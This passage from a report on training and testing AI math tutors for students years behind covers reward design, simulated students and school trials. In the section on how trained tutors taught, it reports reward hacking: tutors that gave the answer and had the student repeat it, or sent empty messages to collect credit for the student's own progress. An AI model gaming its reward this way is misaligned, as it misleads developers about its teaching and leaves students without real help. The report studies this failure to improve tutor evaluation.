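If two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, the researchers treated the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these pairs.

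The trained model's replies had a predicted 65% chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's replies and 45% for the human tutors'. GPT-4o rated the teaching in the trained model's replies about as highly as in its own. The higher predicted chance came mainly from easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has confused her sales with her profit. GPT-4o's reply gave the profit on half a dozen and left the student to work out the total, with a predicted 59% chance of success. The trained model's reply was "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?", with a predicted 84% chance.

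For a student who is behind, this reward has the advantage of favouring questions she can answer. But it never requires the tutor to make the questions harder again, and a student who can halve 50 may still not understand profit. GPT-4o's ratings were meant to discourage questions that are too simple, but they can't show whether the student is making progress.

The predictions are also hard to check. Two volunteers ranked tutor replies by how likely each was to get a correct answer from a student, and their rankings agreed barely more than they would by chance. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test the tutor with real students.

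### Testing the same problem afterwards

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, waited until the end of the conversation. Their method, known as TutorRL, has a tutor help a simulated student with one problem for up to 16 messages. The simulated student then tries the same problem several times, with the conversation still in view. Other language models judge whether the tutor gave the answer away or was unhelpful. The reward is

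reward = share of correct attempts − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the conversation, otherwise 0).

The penalty λ decides whether giving away the answer pays. Suppose that a tutor who states the answer gets the student to 100% and one who guides the student gets it to 70%. With no penalty, stating the answer earns 1 and guiding earns 0.7. With λ at 0.5, stating the answer earns only 0.5, so guiding is better. The results followed this logic:

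| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 31 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25 points | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21 points | 5.4% |

The rise of 36 points is not evidence of learning, since the student could copy the answer from the conversation. A developer also has to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, and a larger one didn't always help, since the tutor gave away more answers at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.75. A tutor can also be too restrained. A version of Google's LearnLM gave the answer away in only 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's success rate by just 4 points. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a later test on different problems would be a real measure of learning.

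### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

*The Assistance Dilemma*, by Jakub Macina, Manu Kapur and Mrinmaya Sachan, changes the test so that copying the answer no longer helps. The tutor sees the problem and the conversation, but has to work out the solution itself. It also has to infer, from what the student writes, what the student already knows and which mistakes it tends to make. A good question can therefore help both by revealing a misunderstanding and by getting the student to correct it.

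After the conversation, the student gets a new problem that needs the same method. For example, a student who was tutored on finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 then has to find the sum for 34,034. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these variants, and the researchers kept one only if the model got the same answer when it solved the variant again from scratch. The final dataset has 8,671 pairs of problems.

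During the test, "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor said, so the student sees only its own messages. A tutor's explanation can therefore raise the score only if it led the student to write something useful.

The tutor must also meet two conditions, which another language model checks. First, everything it says must be correct, and it must not leave a student's mistake uncorrected. Second, it must not give away the solution. It breaks this rule if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out all the steps and leaves only the arithmetic. Phrasing any of these as a question still breaks the rule.

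To calculate the gain, the researchers had the student try the new problem 16 times before the conversation and 16 times after it. If *pre* and *post* are the shares of correct attempts, then

gain = (*post* − *pre*) / (1 − *pre*), if *post* is higher than *pre*, and otherwise *post* − *pre*.

The first line divides the improvement by the most that the student could have improved:

| Correct before | Correct after | Calculation | Gain |
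|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.6 | −0.2 |

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 both close half of the remaining gap, so both score 0.5. But a rise of 0.2 scores twice as much when it starts from 0.6 as when it starts from 0.2.

If the tutor breaks either condition, its reward is −0.2, however much the student improved. If it meets both, its reward is the student's gain, reduced if its replies exceed an allowance of 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. A tutor whose replies were all 300 tokens long would get half the reward. A similar deduction applies to the tutor's private reasoning before each reply.

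### How the trained tutors taught

Macina, Kapur and Sachan trained tutors of four sizes with these rules. The largest tutor's average gain on 494 new problems rose from 0.22 to 0.29. A scoring model from a separate benchmark rated its replies above those of human tutors 89% of the time, up from 82% before training. In conversations with real students from Eedi, however, its result fell slightly, from 84% to 82%.

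In simulated lessons, the share of the largest tutor's moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, while the share that asked the student to justify something rose from 9% to 21.8%. Asking for reasons was not part of the reward, although the tutor's written instructions during training included leaving the thinking to the student.

The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time, using the smallest tutor:

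| Version | Gain on the new problem | Solution given away | Preferred to the human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the two conditions, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, twice as often as with them, and the student's gain hardly changed. Hiding the tutor's words made giving away answers less useful, but nothing penalized it, so training didn't eliminate it. The 13% in the third row is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't give anything away. Each version was trained only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

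Tutors also found ways around the test during development. Some gave the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so that it appeared in the student's own messages. Others sent messages with no content and were rewarded for progress the student made by itself. Much of the gain apparently comes from the student's own attempts. Even two older tutors that gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14.

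Macina, Kapur and Sachan conclude that the simulated gain is too weak a measure for ranking tutors, so they rely on outside benchmarks instead. But those benchmarks rate how good the teaching looks, so the main evidence for a tutor trained on how much students learn still comes from judging its replies.

### What the reward misses for a student years behind

The test problem needs the same method as the tutored one. If the tutored problem is x/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, the test might be x/3 + 1/4 = 11/12. This is a problem for the grade 8 girl from Rajasthan, who isn't ready for either because she still needs three earlier lessons, including one on equivalent fractions.

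Suppose one tutor spends the conversation on equivalent fractions, and the student masters them. She still can't solve the test equation, so her score and the tutor's reward stay at zero. A second tutor instead leads her through the class's equation one question at a time. By imitating the steps she wrote down, she then solves the test equation in one attempt out of ten, so this tutor gets a reward of 0.1. She still doesn't understand equivalent fractions, and she may have forgotten the steps by next week.

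A tutor can send up to 11 messages in a conversation, and it is rewarded for briefly returning to an earlier skill if this helps the student solve the new problem in the same conversation. That may be enough for a student who lacks a single prerequisite. But the tutor gets no direct reward for the first of several lessons if they help the student only once all of them are complete.

Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and ask students to work independently, which helps students over many problems. Macina, Kapur and Sachan's method ends each episode after one problem, so this benefit would come too late to be counted. After training, the tutor's requests for independent work fell to 0%. Lessons on material from earlier grades would probably disappear for the same reason, since most of their benefit also comes later. This is an inference from the method's design, because the researchers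 did not study remediation.

The choice of training problems also excludes such students. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only problems that the simulated student could already solve between 1% and 60% of the time, and the newer method drew on the same collection. Leaving out impossible problems is practical, because if the simulated student fails the test after every conversation, all the conversations get the same score and the tutor has nothing to learn from. But for a student four grades behind, most of her class's problems are impossible.

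A longer episode, with a test after several lessons, could reward a tutor for going back to earlier material. But training never changes the simulated student in this method, and the student retains nothing outside the current conversation. A developer would have to carry its messages from one lesson to the next or build a simulated student whose knowledge changes.

Programs that choose lessons, rather than write them, already use longer time horizons. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a program that picks either a new topic or an old one to review, and is rewarded for both learning and remembering. It also accounts for students dropping out, which long detours through old material might cause. A developer could let a program like this choose the prerequisite and train the language model only to teach the chosen lesson. The test after a lesson on equivalent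 fractions would then be another problem on equivalent fractions, so the masked test would credit the model for teaching that lesson.

The simulated student in *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what remediation needs. It has a map of the skills behind a problem and their prerequisites, and it tracks which ones it has mastered as the conversation proceeds. However, the tutor's reward comes from a language model that rates the teaching for qualities such as adaptivity and emotional support, not from a test of the student. Because the rating model can see the student's state, it could in principle reward a tutor for returning to a missing prerequisite. But the map covers only the skills needed for one problem, and Chang and colleagues say their method doesn't model long-term learning.

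### How a small model's mistakes differ from a child's

Strong language models mostly fail when asked to imitate a weak student. *The Assistance Dilemma* avoids this problem by using a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the student and having it answer as well as it can. Its mistakes are therefore real, and the tutor can earn a reward only by changing what this model gets wrong.

Such mistakes partly resemble children's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong option 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time, compared with about 33% for picking a wrong option at random. But the same wrong answer can have different causes, as with the student who answered 14 to 7², so a tutor that learns to correct the reason for a model's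 error may not have learned to help a child who makes the same one.

The bigger difference is that the model fails like a fairly advanced student who is unreliable on hard problems, while the girl from Rajasthan lacks several years of basic arithmetic. A model that can sometimes add up the prime factors of 85,085 probably has no trouble with equivalent fractions. A tutor trained on such a model therefore has little reason to look for gaps from years earlier. Macina, Kapur and Sachan acknowledge that language models lack a child's working memory, emotions and the misconceptions typical of each age. A review, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), also finds that current models struggle to reproduce them.

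### Tests of simulated students against real ones

The most direct comparison uses real conversations between middle-school students and human tutors on Eedi. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, had models write the student's next message and compared it with what the student had actually written. The table covers the messages in which the real student made a mistake:

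| Simulated student | Made the same mistake |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, with instructions to act as a student | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, with instructions to act as a student | 2% |
| Small Llama models trained on real conversations | 5 to 8% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of how this student behaved | 19% |

The summary in the last row came from the same conversation and described the student's errors, so this model was given part of the answers. It still missed four out of five mistakes. Models given only instructions also answered correctly too often. A tutor trained on such students would get little practice with real misunderstandings and might overestimate how well its explanations work.

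The test is very strict, because nobody can predict exactly what a student will say next, and the researchers don't know how high a perfect simulator would score. A tutor may need only a plausible mix of mistakes, not the exact mistake at each moment. The study didn't include a small model answering as well as it can without playing a role, so its results apply only loosely to the frozen student in *The Assistance Dilemma*.

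Simulated students also write differently from real ones. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) found that a model instructed to act as a student wrote 66 words per message, while real students wrote about 25 to the same AI tutor. Training the model on real students' messages brought its message length much closer to theirs. Those messages came from Polygence, a company whose students do research projects with PhD-level tutors, so probably few of these students are years behind in school. A developer who wants to simulate a student with large gaps in knowledge realistically would need conversations with such students.

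For training a tutor, how a simulated student learns matters more than whether it sounds real. Experts who saw replies from Chang and colleagues' simulated student mixed with real students' replies from Eedi could tell which were which only 61.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That is a good result for single replies, but it doesn't show whether the simulated student would learn from a lesson as a child does. If simulated students improve after any clear explanation but real ones need a week of practice, the tutor will learn to explain once and move on.

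One partial check is to test the trained tutor with other simulated students. With each of three simulators, Chang and colleagues' tutor scored 11 to 15 points higher than the model it started from. This makes it less likely that the tutor had only learned the quirks of one simulator, but all three were language models and may share the same faults.

None of these four methods has been tested on real students' learning, which is common in the field. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 10 measured learning in real people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

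## What happened when AI tutors were given to students who were behind

Probably the largest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools took place in remedial mathematics lessons in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed about 2,500 students in 18 middle schools from 2024 to 2026. The students already attended a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In randomly chosen grades, students spent these sessions on Khan Academy exercises and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Students in the other grades continued their usual remedial work.

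### Two years of Khanmigo

The district tests every student three times a year with Measures of Academic Progress (MAP), which scores all grades on a single scale. Khan Academy imported each student's latest score and used it to assign exercises at the student's level in four areas, including geometry and number systems. Teachers could change the placement. In the chat, Khanmigo gave hints and asked guiding questions but didn't give answers, much like the tutor with safeguards in the Turkish trial.

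Oreopoulos and Low also used MAP to measure the results. Its single scale lets it detect progress on material from earlier grades. But MAP scores also determined the exercises, so the test may favour students who practised what it measures. Tennessee's state test isn't used for placement and would be a useful check, but the August 2026 version of the paper doesn't include those results.

On average, the Tennessee students began each term about 0.7 SD below the local average for their grade, or roughly 13 points on the MAP scale. According to the national norms given in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026), students typically gain ten points over a school year in grades 5 and 6, and seven in grades 7 and 8. By that rough measure, the Tennessee students were one to two years behind, much closer to their grade level than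 the girl from Rajasthan.

| Period | Effect on MAP mathematics, per school year |
|---|---|
| First year | 0.02 SD |
| Second year | 0.08 SD |
| Both years together | 0.06 SD |
| Second year, for a student who took part all year | 0.14 SD |

The first-year effect could easily be zero, and the combined effect falls just short of statistical significance. The second-year effect was clearly positive, but the difference between the two years could be due to chance.

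For the last row, Oreopoulos and Low kept students in the analysis even after they had caught up and left the remedial sessions. Dropping them would have removed many of the students who had gained most. In the second year, students in the Khanmigo grades were in the sessions for about 61% of their terms. Dividing the effect of 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year in the programme. This assumes that the programme did nothing for students after they left, so 0.14 SD is too high if they kept benefiting.

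An effect of 0.14 SD is about 2.7 points. At about $15 per student per year, the programme is good value, but a student who starts 13 points behind would need almost five years of such gains to catch up, and middle school lasts only three.

More practice might have helped. The timetable allowed over two hours a week, but students averaged 30 minutes on Khan Academy, partly because schools cancelled or shortened sessions. In the second year, students still in the remedial programme averaged 45 minutes.

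An earlier trial in Ghana, reported by Owen Henkel and colleagues in 2024, found a much larger gain. It tested Rori, an AI mathematics tutor that students use through WhatsApp. Oreopoulos and Low put the gain at about 0.36 SD, from two sessions a week across eleven schools. This was an early result from few schools. Rori also supplemented ordinary teaching, while Khanmigo replaced other remedial work, so extra time could account for some of the difference. Oreopoulos and Low's summary gives neither the students' starting level nor the grades the test covered, so the result can't show whether Rori helped students recover earlier material.

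### The right exercises or the conversation

The Tennessee trial can't show how much of the gain came from Khanmigo. Students in the chosen grades got the AI tutor together with exercises assigned by their test scores and a fixed path through them. No group got only the exercises or only the tutor. A total effect of 0.08 SD could be 0.08 from the exercises and nothing from the tutor, 0.04 from each, or 0.10 from the exercises and a loss of 0.02 from the tutor. The Taipei trial avoided this problem by giving both groups the same chatbot and changing only how the program chose practice problems.

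The comparison classes also make the result harder to interpret. In those sessions, comparison classes at four of the 18 schools used only software, those at ten mixed software with other work, and those at four used no software. The software included adaptive programs such as Waggle and IXL, so many comparison students may also have worked near their own level. The trial therefore probably understates what placement by test score would do for students who otherwise get only grade-level work.

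Oreopoulos and Low think most of the gain came from the practice. They estimate an effect of about 0.07 SD for every ten hours on the platform. An earlier study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor found 0.05 SD on average and 0.09 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Mindspark, which also has no language model, had an effect of about 0.07 SD per ten hours in Rajasthan. The match is partly luck, because a standard deviation isn't the same amount of learning in Tennessee and Rajasthan, but practice alone could explain the Khanmigo figure.

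Within the Khanmigo grades, students who mastered more skills per week also gained more on MAP. Oreopoulos and Low found no such link for chatting more once they controlled for the number of skills mastered. This is weak evidence that chatting doesn't help, because if it helps students master skills, controlling for mastered skills hides that benefit. Students may also chat more when they are struggling. Students' low use of the tutor is a stronger reason to doubt that it had much effect.

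### Students who don't ask

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match 563 students' messages to the exercises they were doing. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. An exercise session lasted from the start of one exercise to the start of the next, and clicking on a suggested question counted as a message.

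| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested question | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

A number is often the natural reply to Khanmigo's questions, so the short answers don't necessarily mean that students weren't trying. Still, only about one message in seven contained much of the student's own thinking.

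A student who lacks the basics may not know enough to ask for the help she needs. Suppose the girl from Rajasthan gets stuck on x/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. To ask why 1/3 becomes 2/6, she would have to know that subtracting fractions requires a common denominator, which she hasn't learned. She can only type "I don't get it" or type nothing. Neither shows whether her problem is with fractions, equations or the wording, so a tutor that waits for her question gets almost no information about her level.

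Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that students often struggle to form the questions a chat tutor needs, according to a Chalkbeat article that Oreopoulos and Low cite. Oreopoulos and Low put more weight on motivation. Asking for help takes effort now and brings benefits later, if at all, and weak students are the least likely to seek it. One student told Khanmigo to just give the answer because there was no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. The records don't show which students couldn't ask for help and which didn't care to, and both were probably true of some students.

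The exercises provide much more evidence than the chat. Over the year, the 563 students had 56,362 exercise sessions with a mistake, or about 100 each. They sent 94,485 messages, but only 14.5% had mathematical substance, or about 24 per student. The typical student sent fewer, because a few heavy users raise the average. Wrong answers are ambiguous, since they can come from slips or misread questions, but a tutor gets them without waiting for the student to say anything. In Tennessee, too, a test rather than the chat set the level of the exercises.

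### Starting the conversation for the student

Partway through the trial, on 29 January 2026, Khan Academy tried a simple remedy by making Khanmigo open automatically shortly after an exercise page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, whether or not they had just made a mistake. Opening the chat automatically saves students a click, but they still have to work out what to say. Khan Academy has since redesigned the program to bring Khanmigo in throughout practice, but too late for the trial to measure the effect.

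*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion experiment in the same district, in which the tutor responded to mistakes. In March 2026, nearly 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 used a program called NUMI for one class period. Half, chosen at random, saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. For the other half, a wrong answer could open a walkthrough in which an AI tutor named the likely misconception and led the student through the solution one question at a time.

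The program also required half of the students in each group to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The idea was to give them a reason to understand their mistakes. Oreopoulos and Low describe the experiment as testing required use of the tutor, but students could skip a walkthrough, so the rule pushed them towards the tutor without forcing them to use it. The table covers the students who had to get three in a row:

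| Outcome | Worked solutions | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer right after a mistake | 32% | 40% |
| Further attempts until a right answer | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until a right answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Right answer a week later on the first topic practised | 37% | 40% |

Students used this tutor more readily than Khanmigo. They averaged 2.3 walkthroughs in the one lesson, and 42% typed at least one message with real mathematics in it. They needed fewer attempts but more time to recover from mistakes, so they got through fewer questions. If the tutor made no difference, a gain as large as the one measured a week later would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time. Without the three-in-a-row rule, the tutor produced no gain on the later test.

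The result is less encouraging for students who are behind. Among those at or below the median in mathematics, 26.7% of the AI group and 26.3% of the others answered the practised question correctly a week later. In the upper half, the figures were 49.5% and 46.5%. The results for these smaller groups are too noisy to prove that weak students gained less, but the tutor may not have had much to offer them. Whole classes took part, and students of every level practised topics from their enrolled grade, such as equations with the unknown on both sides in grade 8. A walkthrough can help a student solve the next similar problem without teaching the earlier skill she lacks. The later test had only four questions, all on that grade's topics, so it could not have detected progress on earlier material.

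The three-in-a-row rule was also a poor test of mastery. Among students with worked solutions, it raised the share who got three right in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but it did not improve their results a week later. Students under this rule attempted about ten questions on that exercise, and a student who gets each question right half the time has a 51% chance of getting three in a row in ten questions. A tutor that moves students up from grade 4 work after such a streak will often do so too early.

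Google's trial of LearnLM with real students more fully avoided the problem of students not asking questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, covers 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. They worked through short units of multiple-choice questions on Eedi. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the program showed a prewritten hint or opened a chat, depending on the student's randomly assigned group. Each chat was also randomly assigned to either a human tutor or LearnLM, and a human tutor checked every LearnLM message before it was sent.

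Eedi writes each wrong option to match a known misconception, so LearnLM started with the question, the student's answer and the misconception that probably led to it, and the student didn't have to explain what was wrong. Students got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over hints is fairly secure, but its advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

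Human tutors sent about three quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. The trial therefore shows how LearnLM performs when an experienced teacher supervises it. A weak student left alone with it might well have given up.

The schools had not picked these students for being behind, and the outcome was measured with a question on the next topic in the same sequence, not with a test of material from earlier grades. LearnLM's instructions adapted only how it talked to a student's level. It was instructed to "discuss more abstract ideas" with anyone in Year 9, and to use "brief, simple language" with anyone likely to score below 50% on the quiz. Both instructions would have applied to a Year 9 student who was years behind, but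 neither called for going back to an earlier skill.

### Adding people

Students who won't start a conversation with software might do so if someone encourages them. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues tested this in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), using two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor. One trial had 174 children in grades 1 to 5 after school, and the other had 181 children in grades 1 to 3 during the school day. All the children were supposed to get at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some used the tutor alone, and others sat in small groups with a person who encouraged them and sorted out technical problems but didn't teach reading. This person worked for the after-school programme in the first district and was an older pupil in the second.

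Even with time set aside, nearly half of the children working alone never used the tutor. Including those children, the group averaged 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other. The company behind the tutor says children need about 30 minutes a week to benefit. A human helper added one minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second. Children with a helper read 71 to 80% more stories, but the extra time totaled less than two hours over the whole trial. Their reading scores did not improve.

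The children who used the tutor when working alone tended to be the stronger readers. Robinson and colleagues didn't specifically recruit children who were behind, and they don't report the children's grade levels. They measured outcomes with the districts' ordinary end-of-year reading tests, but the children used the tutor so little that no test could have provided much evidence about whether it taught at the right level.

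The study by Gurung and colleagues had a better result with a different kind of help. In it, 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one American school practised on IXL, an adaptive exercise program. The researchers call IXL an AI tutor, but the study involved no conversation with a language model. In spring 2025, university students joined the lessons by video twice a week as tutors. Each tutor went round about four students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test, checking their work and offering help without being asked. Students at or above the median had to request help.

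Time on IXL rose by about 31% in spring, with no clear difference between the two groups. On MAP, however, the weaker students began to catch up with the stronger ones. The weaker students' growth rose from 1.1 times the national norm in autumn, when everyone had only the software, to 1.8 times in spring, while the stronger students' growth fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times the norm.

The evidence for helping weak students before they ask is fragile, though it looks strong. Nobody assigned the help at random, and every student got some kind of human help in spring, so other changes between the two terms could have affected the result. Students just below and just above the median, who were much alike apart from the kind of help they got, grew at rates too similar to tell apart. The school's average gains also varied by grade. Between winter and spring, grade 5 rose by 13 points, over three times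 the norm, while grades 6 and 7 rose by three points each, about normal or slightly below.

Students below their own school's median may not be far behind, and Gurung and colleagues don't report how many grades these students needed to make up. MAP can at least measure their progress on earlier material. The researchers suspect the weakest tenth would need more than one tutor for every four students.

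| Remedy | Effect on use | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat opens with the exercise (Khanmigo) | no detectable change | not measured separately |
| Walkthrough after mistakes, three in a row to move on (NUMI) | 2.3 walkthroughs in one lesson | 3 points on a practised question, possibly chance |
| Chat opens after a mistake, with a human checking (LearnLM) | the program starts each chat | 10 points over prewritten hints on the next topic |
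| Helper encourages children to use an AI reading tutor | 1 to 4.4 minutes more a week | none detected |
| Human tutor goes to weaker students unasked (IXL) | 31% more time, as for students who had to ask | faster growth, not randomized |

The more successful remedies began when a student made a mistake or got a low score, so she didn't have to explain what she was stuck on. But the NUMI and LearnLM conversations were about the problem on the screen, which came from the lesson rather than from a test of the student's level. With Khanmigo, the exercises were at the student's level, but the tutor mostly waited for the student to ask for help. None of these trials placed students with a test that covers earlier grades and then had an AI tutor step in when they made mistakes at that level.

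## Writing down what the tutor should aim for

To train a tutor that tests students on earlier grades and then teaches at the level it finds, a developer has to define success in a way a program can calculate. Rewarding the tutor for syllabus coverage, good ratings or a correct next answer can lead it to give the girl from Rajasthan the wrong lesson. The trials and training studies suggest a better definition, but it is only a proposal assembled from their results, and nobody appears to have trained a tutor on all of it.

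### Building the objective

The tutor should aim to improve what the student can do without help. In the Turkish trial, plain GPT-4 raised practice scores but lowered exam scores, so results during tutoring are a poor target. According to the European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), experiments with generative AI show that students who engage with it constructively tend to learn more, while those who take its answers at face value can learn less.

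Like the Mindspark researchers' own tests, the test of success has to cover several grades. It should also come some weeks after the lesson, so that it doesn't reward steps a student has only copied. And because some skills matter more than others, each needs a weight. For every lesson it could give next, the tutor then calculates

value = sum over all skills of weight × (expected chance of a right answer after the delay − chance before the lesson).

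The starting chance has to come from a test taken before the tutoring. *The Assistance Dilemma* measures it before any conversation, so its tutors can't improve their results by making the student look weaker. A real student could still make herself look weaker by not trying on the first test, so a surprisingly low score is a reason to test her again.

Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022) propose a stricter goal in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*. They call a tutoring system equitable if it teaches every student all the skills in the shortest possible time. They include time because almost any program could bring everyone to the same level with unlimited exercises. They accept that no real system can fully meet this definition, since it would have to know from the start how each student learns.

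Their definition gives all skills equal importance, which is reasonable if the student can finish them all. The girl from Rajasthan probably can't before she leaves school, so her tutor has to use the weights to choose which skills to teach. It may never get round to those with low weights. *Making Evidence Actionable in Adaptive Learning* (2025) describes a system that must address every gap it diagnoses, or openly record where it lacks suitable material. A tutor with limited time could keep a similar list of the gaps it has left for later.

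### One student under three objectives

The girl is ready for lessons on equivalent fractions and two-step equations, but not for her class's lesson on equations with fractions. Suppose her tutor has an hour with her. All the numbers in this example are invented.

An hour on a skill she is ready for, such as equivalent fractions, raises her chance of a right answer six weeks later from 20% to 70%, a gain of 0.5. An hour on the class's equations raises her chance on those by only 0.05, but it also raises her chance on two-step equations by 0.1 because she gets some practice with them. Equivalent fractions have a weight of 4 because percentages, ratios and much of algebra depend on them. Two-step equations have a weight of 3, and the class's equations have a weight of 2. A lesson on equivalent fractions is therefore worth 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and the class's lesson is worth 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.4.

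| What the tutor does with the hour | Covers the syllabus | Chance she calls it helpful | Weighted gain | Weighted gain with an exam in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves her homework equations for her | no | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Teaches the class's equations with fractions | yes | 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Teaches two-step equations | no | 60% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Teaches equivalent fractions | no | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

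A tutor that aims to cover the syllabus teaches a student the equations her class is studying. One that aims to please her now does her homework for her, and one that aims to maximise weighted gain teaches her equivalent fractions.

The last column assumes that the exam will test equations, so the weights on both kinds of equation double. Two-step equations are now the best lesson. The class's equations still come last of the three because she would learn little from them. Their weight would have to rise from 4 to more than 48 before the tutor chose them.

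In six weeks she could do more than one lesson. After two-step equations, the tutor would teach equivalent fractions and then fractions with different denominators. Once she had all three skills, an hour on the class's equations would raise her chance by 0.5 instead of 0.05. At one lesson a week, she could finish all four lessons in four weeks if each one worked the first time. She would then be able to answer one of the many kinds of question on the exam.

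Adding up weighted gains works badly for an exam with a pass mark, because five extra marks may matter little to most students but decide whether a student just below the pass mark stays in school. It may be sensible for that student to rehearse a few standard questions, even if she understands them poorly and forgets them afterwards. A tutor can account for this by estimating her chance of passing and giving that its own weight.

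When one skill prepares a student for another, its weight should also depend on how far ahead the tutor plans. If the tutor plans one lesson at a time, the weight on equivalent fractions should include the gains from the later lessons that this skill makes possible. If it plans a whole year, the sum already includes those gains, and adding them to the weight would count them twice.

### When a question is worth its time

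The tutor might be unsure whether the student knows equivalent fractions. Suppose there is no exam and the tutor estimates a 60% chance that she doesn't. A lesson on a skill she already has is worth nothing, so the expected value of teaching equivalent fractions is 0.6 × 2.0, or 1.2. Teaching two-step equations is worth 1.5, so the tutor would teach those instead.

If a question could show for certain whether the student knows equivalent fractions, the tutor would teach them if she doesn't and two-step equations if she does. The expected value is 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.8, so the question adds 0.3. If an hour of teaching is worth 1.5, a two-minute question takes up teaching time worth 0.05. Even a multiple-choice question with a guess rate of 25% and a slip rate of 10% adds about 0.17.

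A tutor that relies on her enrolled grade might put the chance that she lacks the skill at only 10%. A wrong answer would raise that to 45%, making a lesson on equivalent fractions worth 0.9, still less than 1.5. Neither answer would change the tutor's choice, so it would have no reason to ask. Calculating the value of a question therefore doesn't protect a student from a bad starting assumption.

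These figures cover only the next lesson. A placement test at the start of the year can improve every lesson after it, so it may be worth half an hour even if none of its questions would be worth asking on its own.

### High scores without much learning

Test results take weeks to arrive, so a developer may be tempted to reward the tutor for right answers during lessons instead. The tutor can get more right answers most simply by setting easier work. The objective discourages this as long as it counts only the later test, because a student who already gets 95% of questions on a skill right can gain at most five percentage points on that skill. But if the tutor underestimates her starting level, easy work will look like progress, so the first test has to be long enough to be reliable.

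To avoid keeping a student on earlier material for too long, a tutor should retest her every few weeks and include some questions above her current level. It should also keep a list of the skills she still needs for her class's current lesson and return her to that lesson once she has them. If she stays at the same level for two months, the tutor should tell her teacher.

Moving every student on after the same amount of practice doesn't work either. Suppose a fast learner has a 30% chance of learning a skill from each exercise and a slow learner has a 10% chance. After five exercises, the fast learner has an 83% chance of having the skill and the slow learner has a 41% chance. The slow learner would need 17 exercises to reach 83%.

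Tschiatschek and colleagues developed a version of knowledge tracing that uses several possible learning speeds for each student and gives more weight to those that fit the student's answers. In their experiments, tutoring based on this version was more effective and more equitable than tutoring based on the standard one. They also found that a model can seem fair when judged by how well it predicts students' answers and still lead to unfair decisions about when to stop practising. Developers therefore have to check what students have learned by the time the tutor moves them on.

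A tutor that has seen the test can teach the test questions instead of the skills, as may have happened with the short test in Côte d'Ivoire. The final test should use questions that the tutor has never seen, written by someone other than its developer. Some should require students to apply a skill to an unfamiliar problem. Catch Up in Zambia achieved little on problems of this kind.

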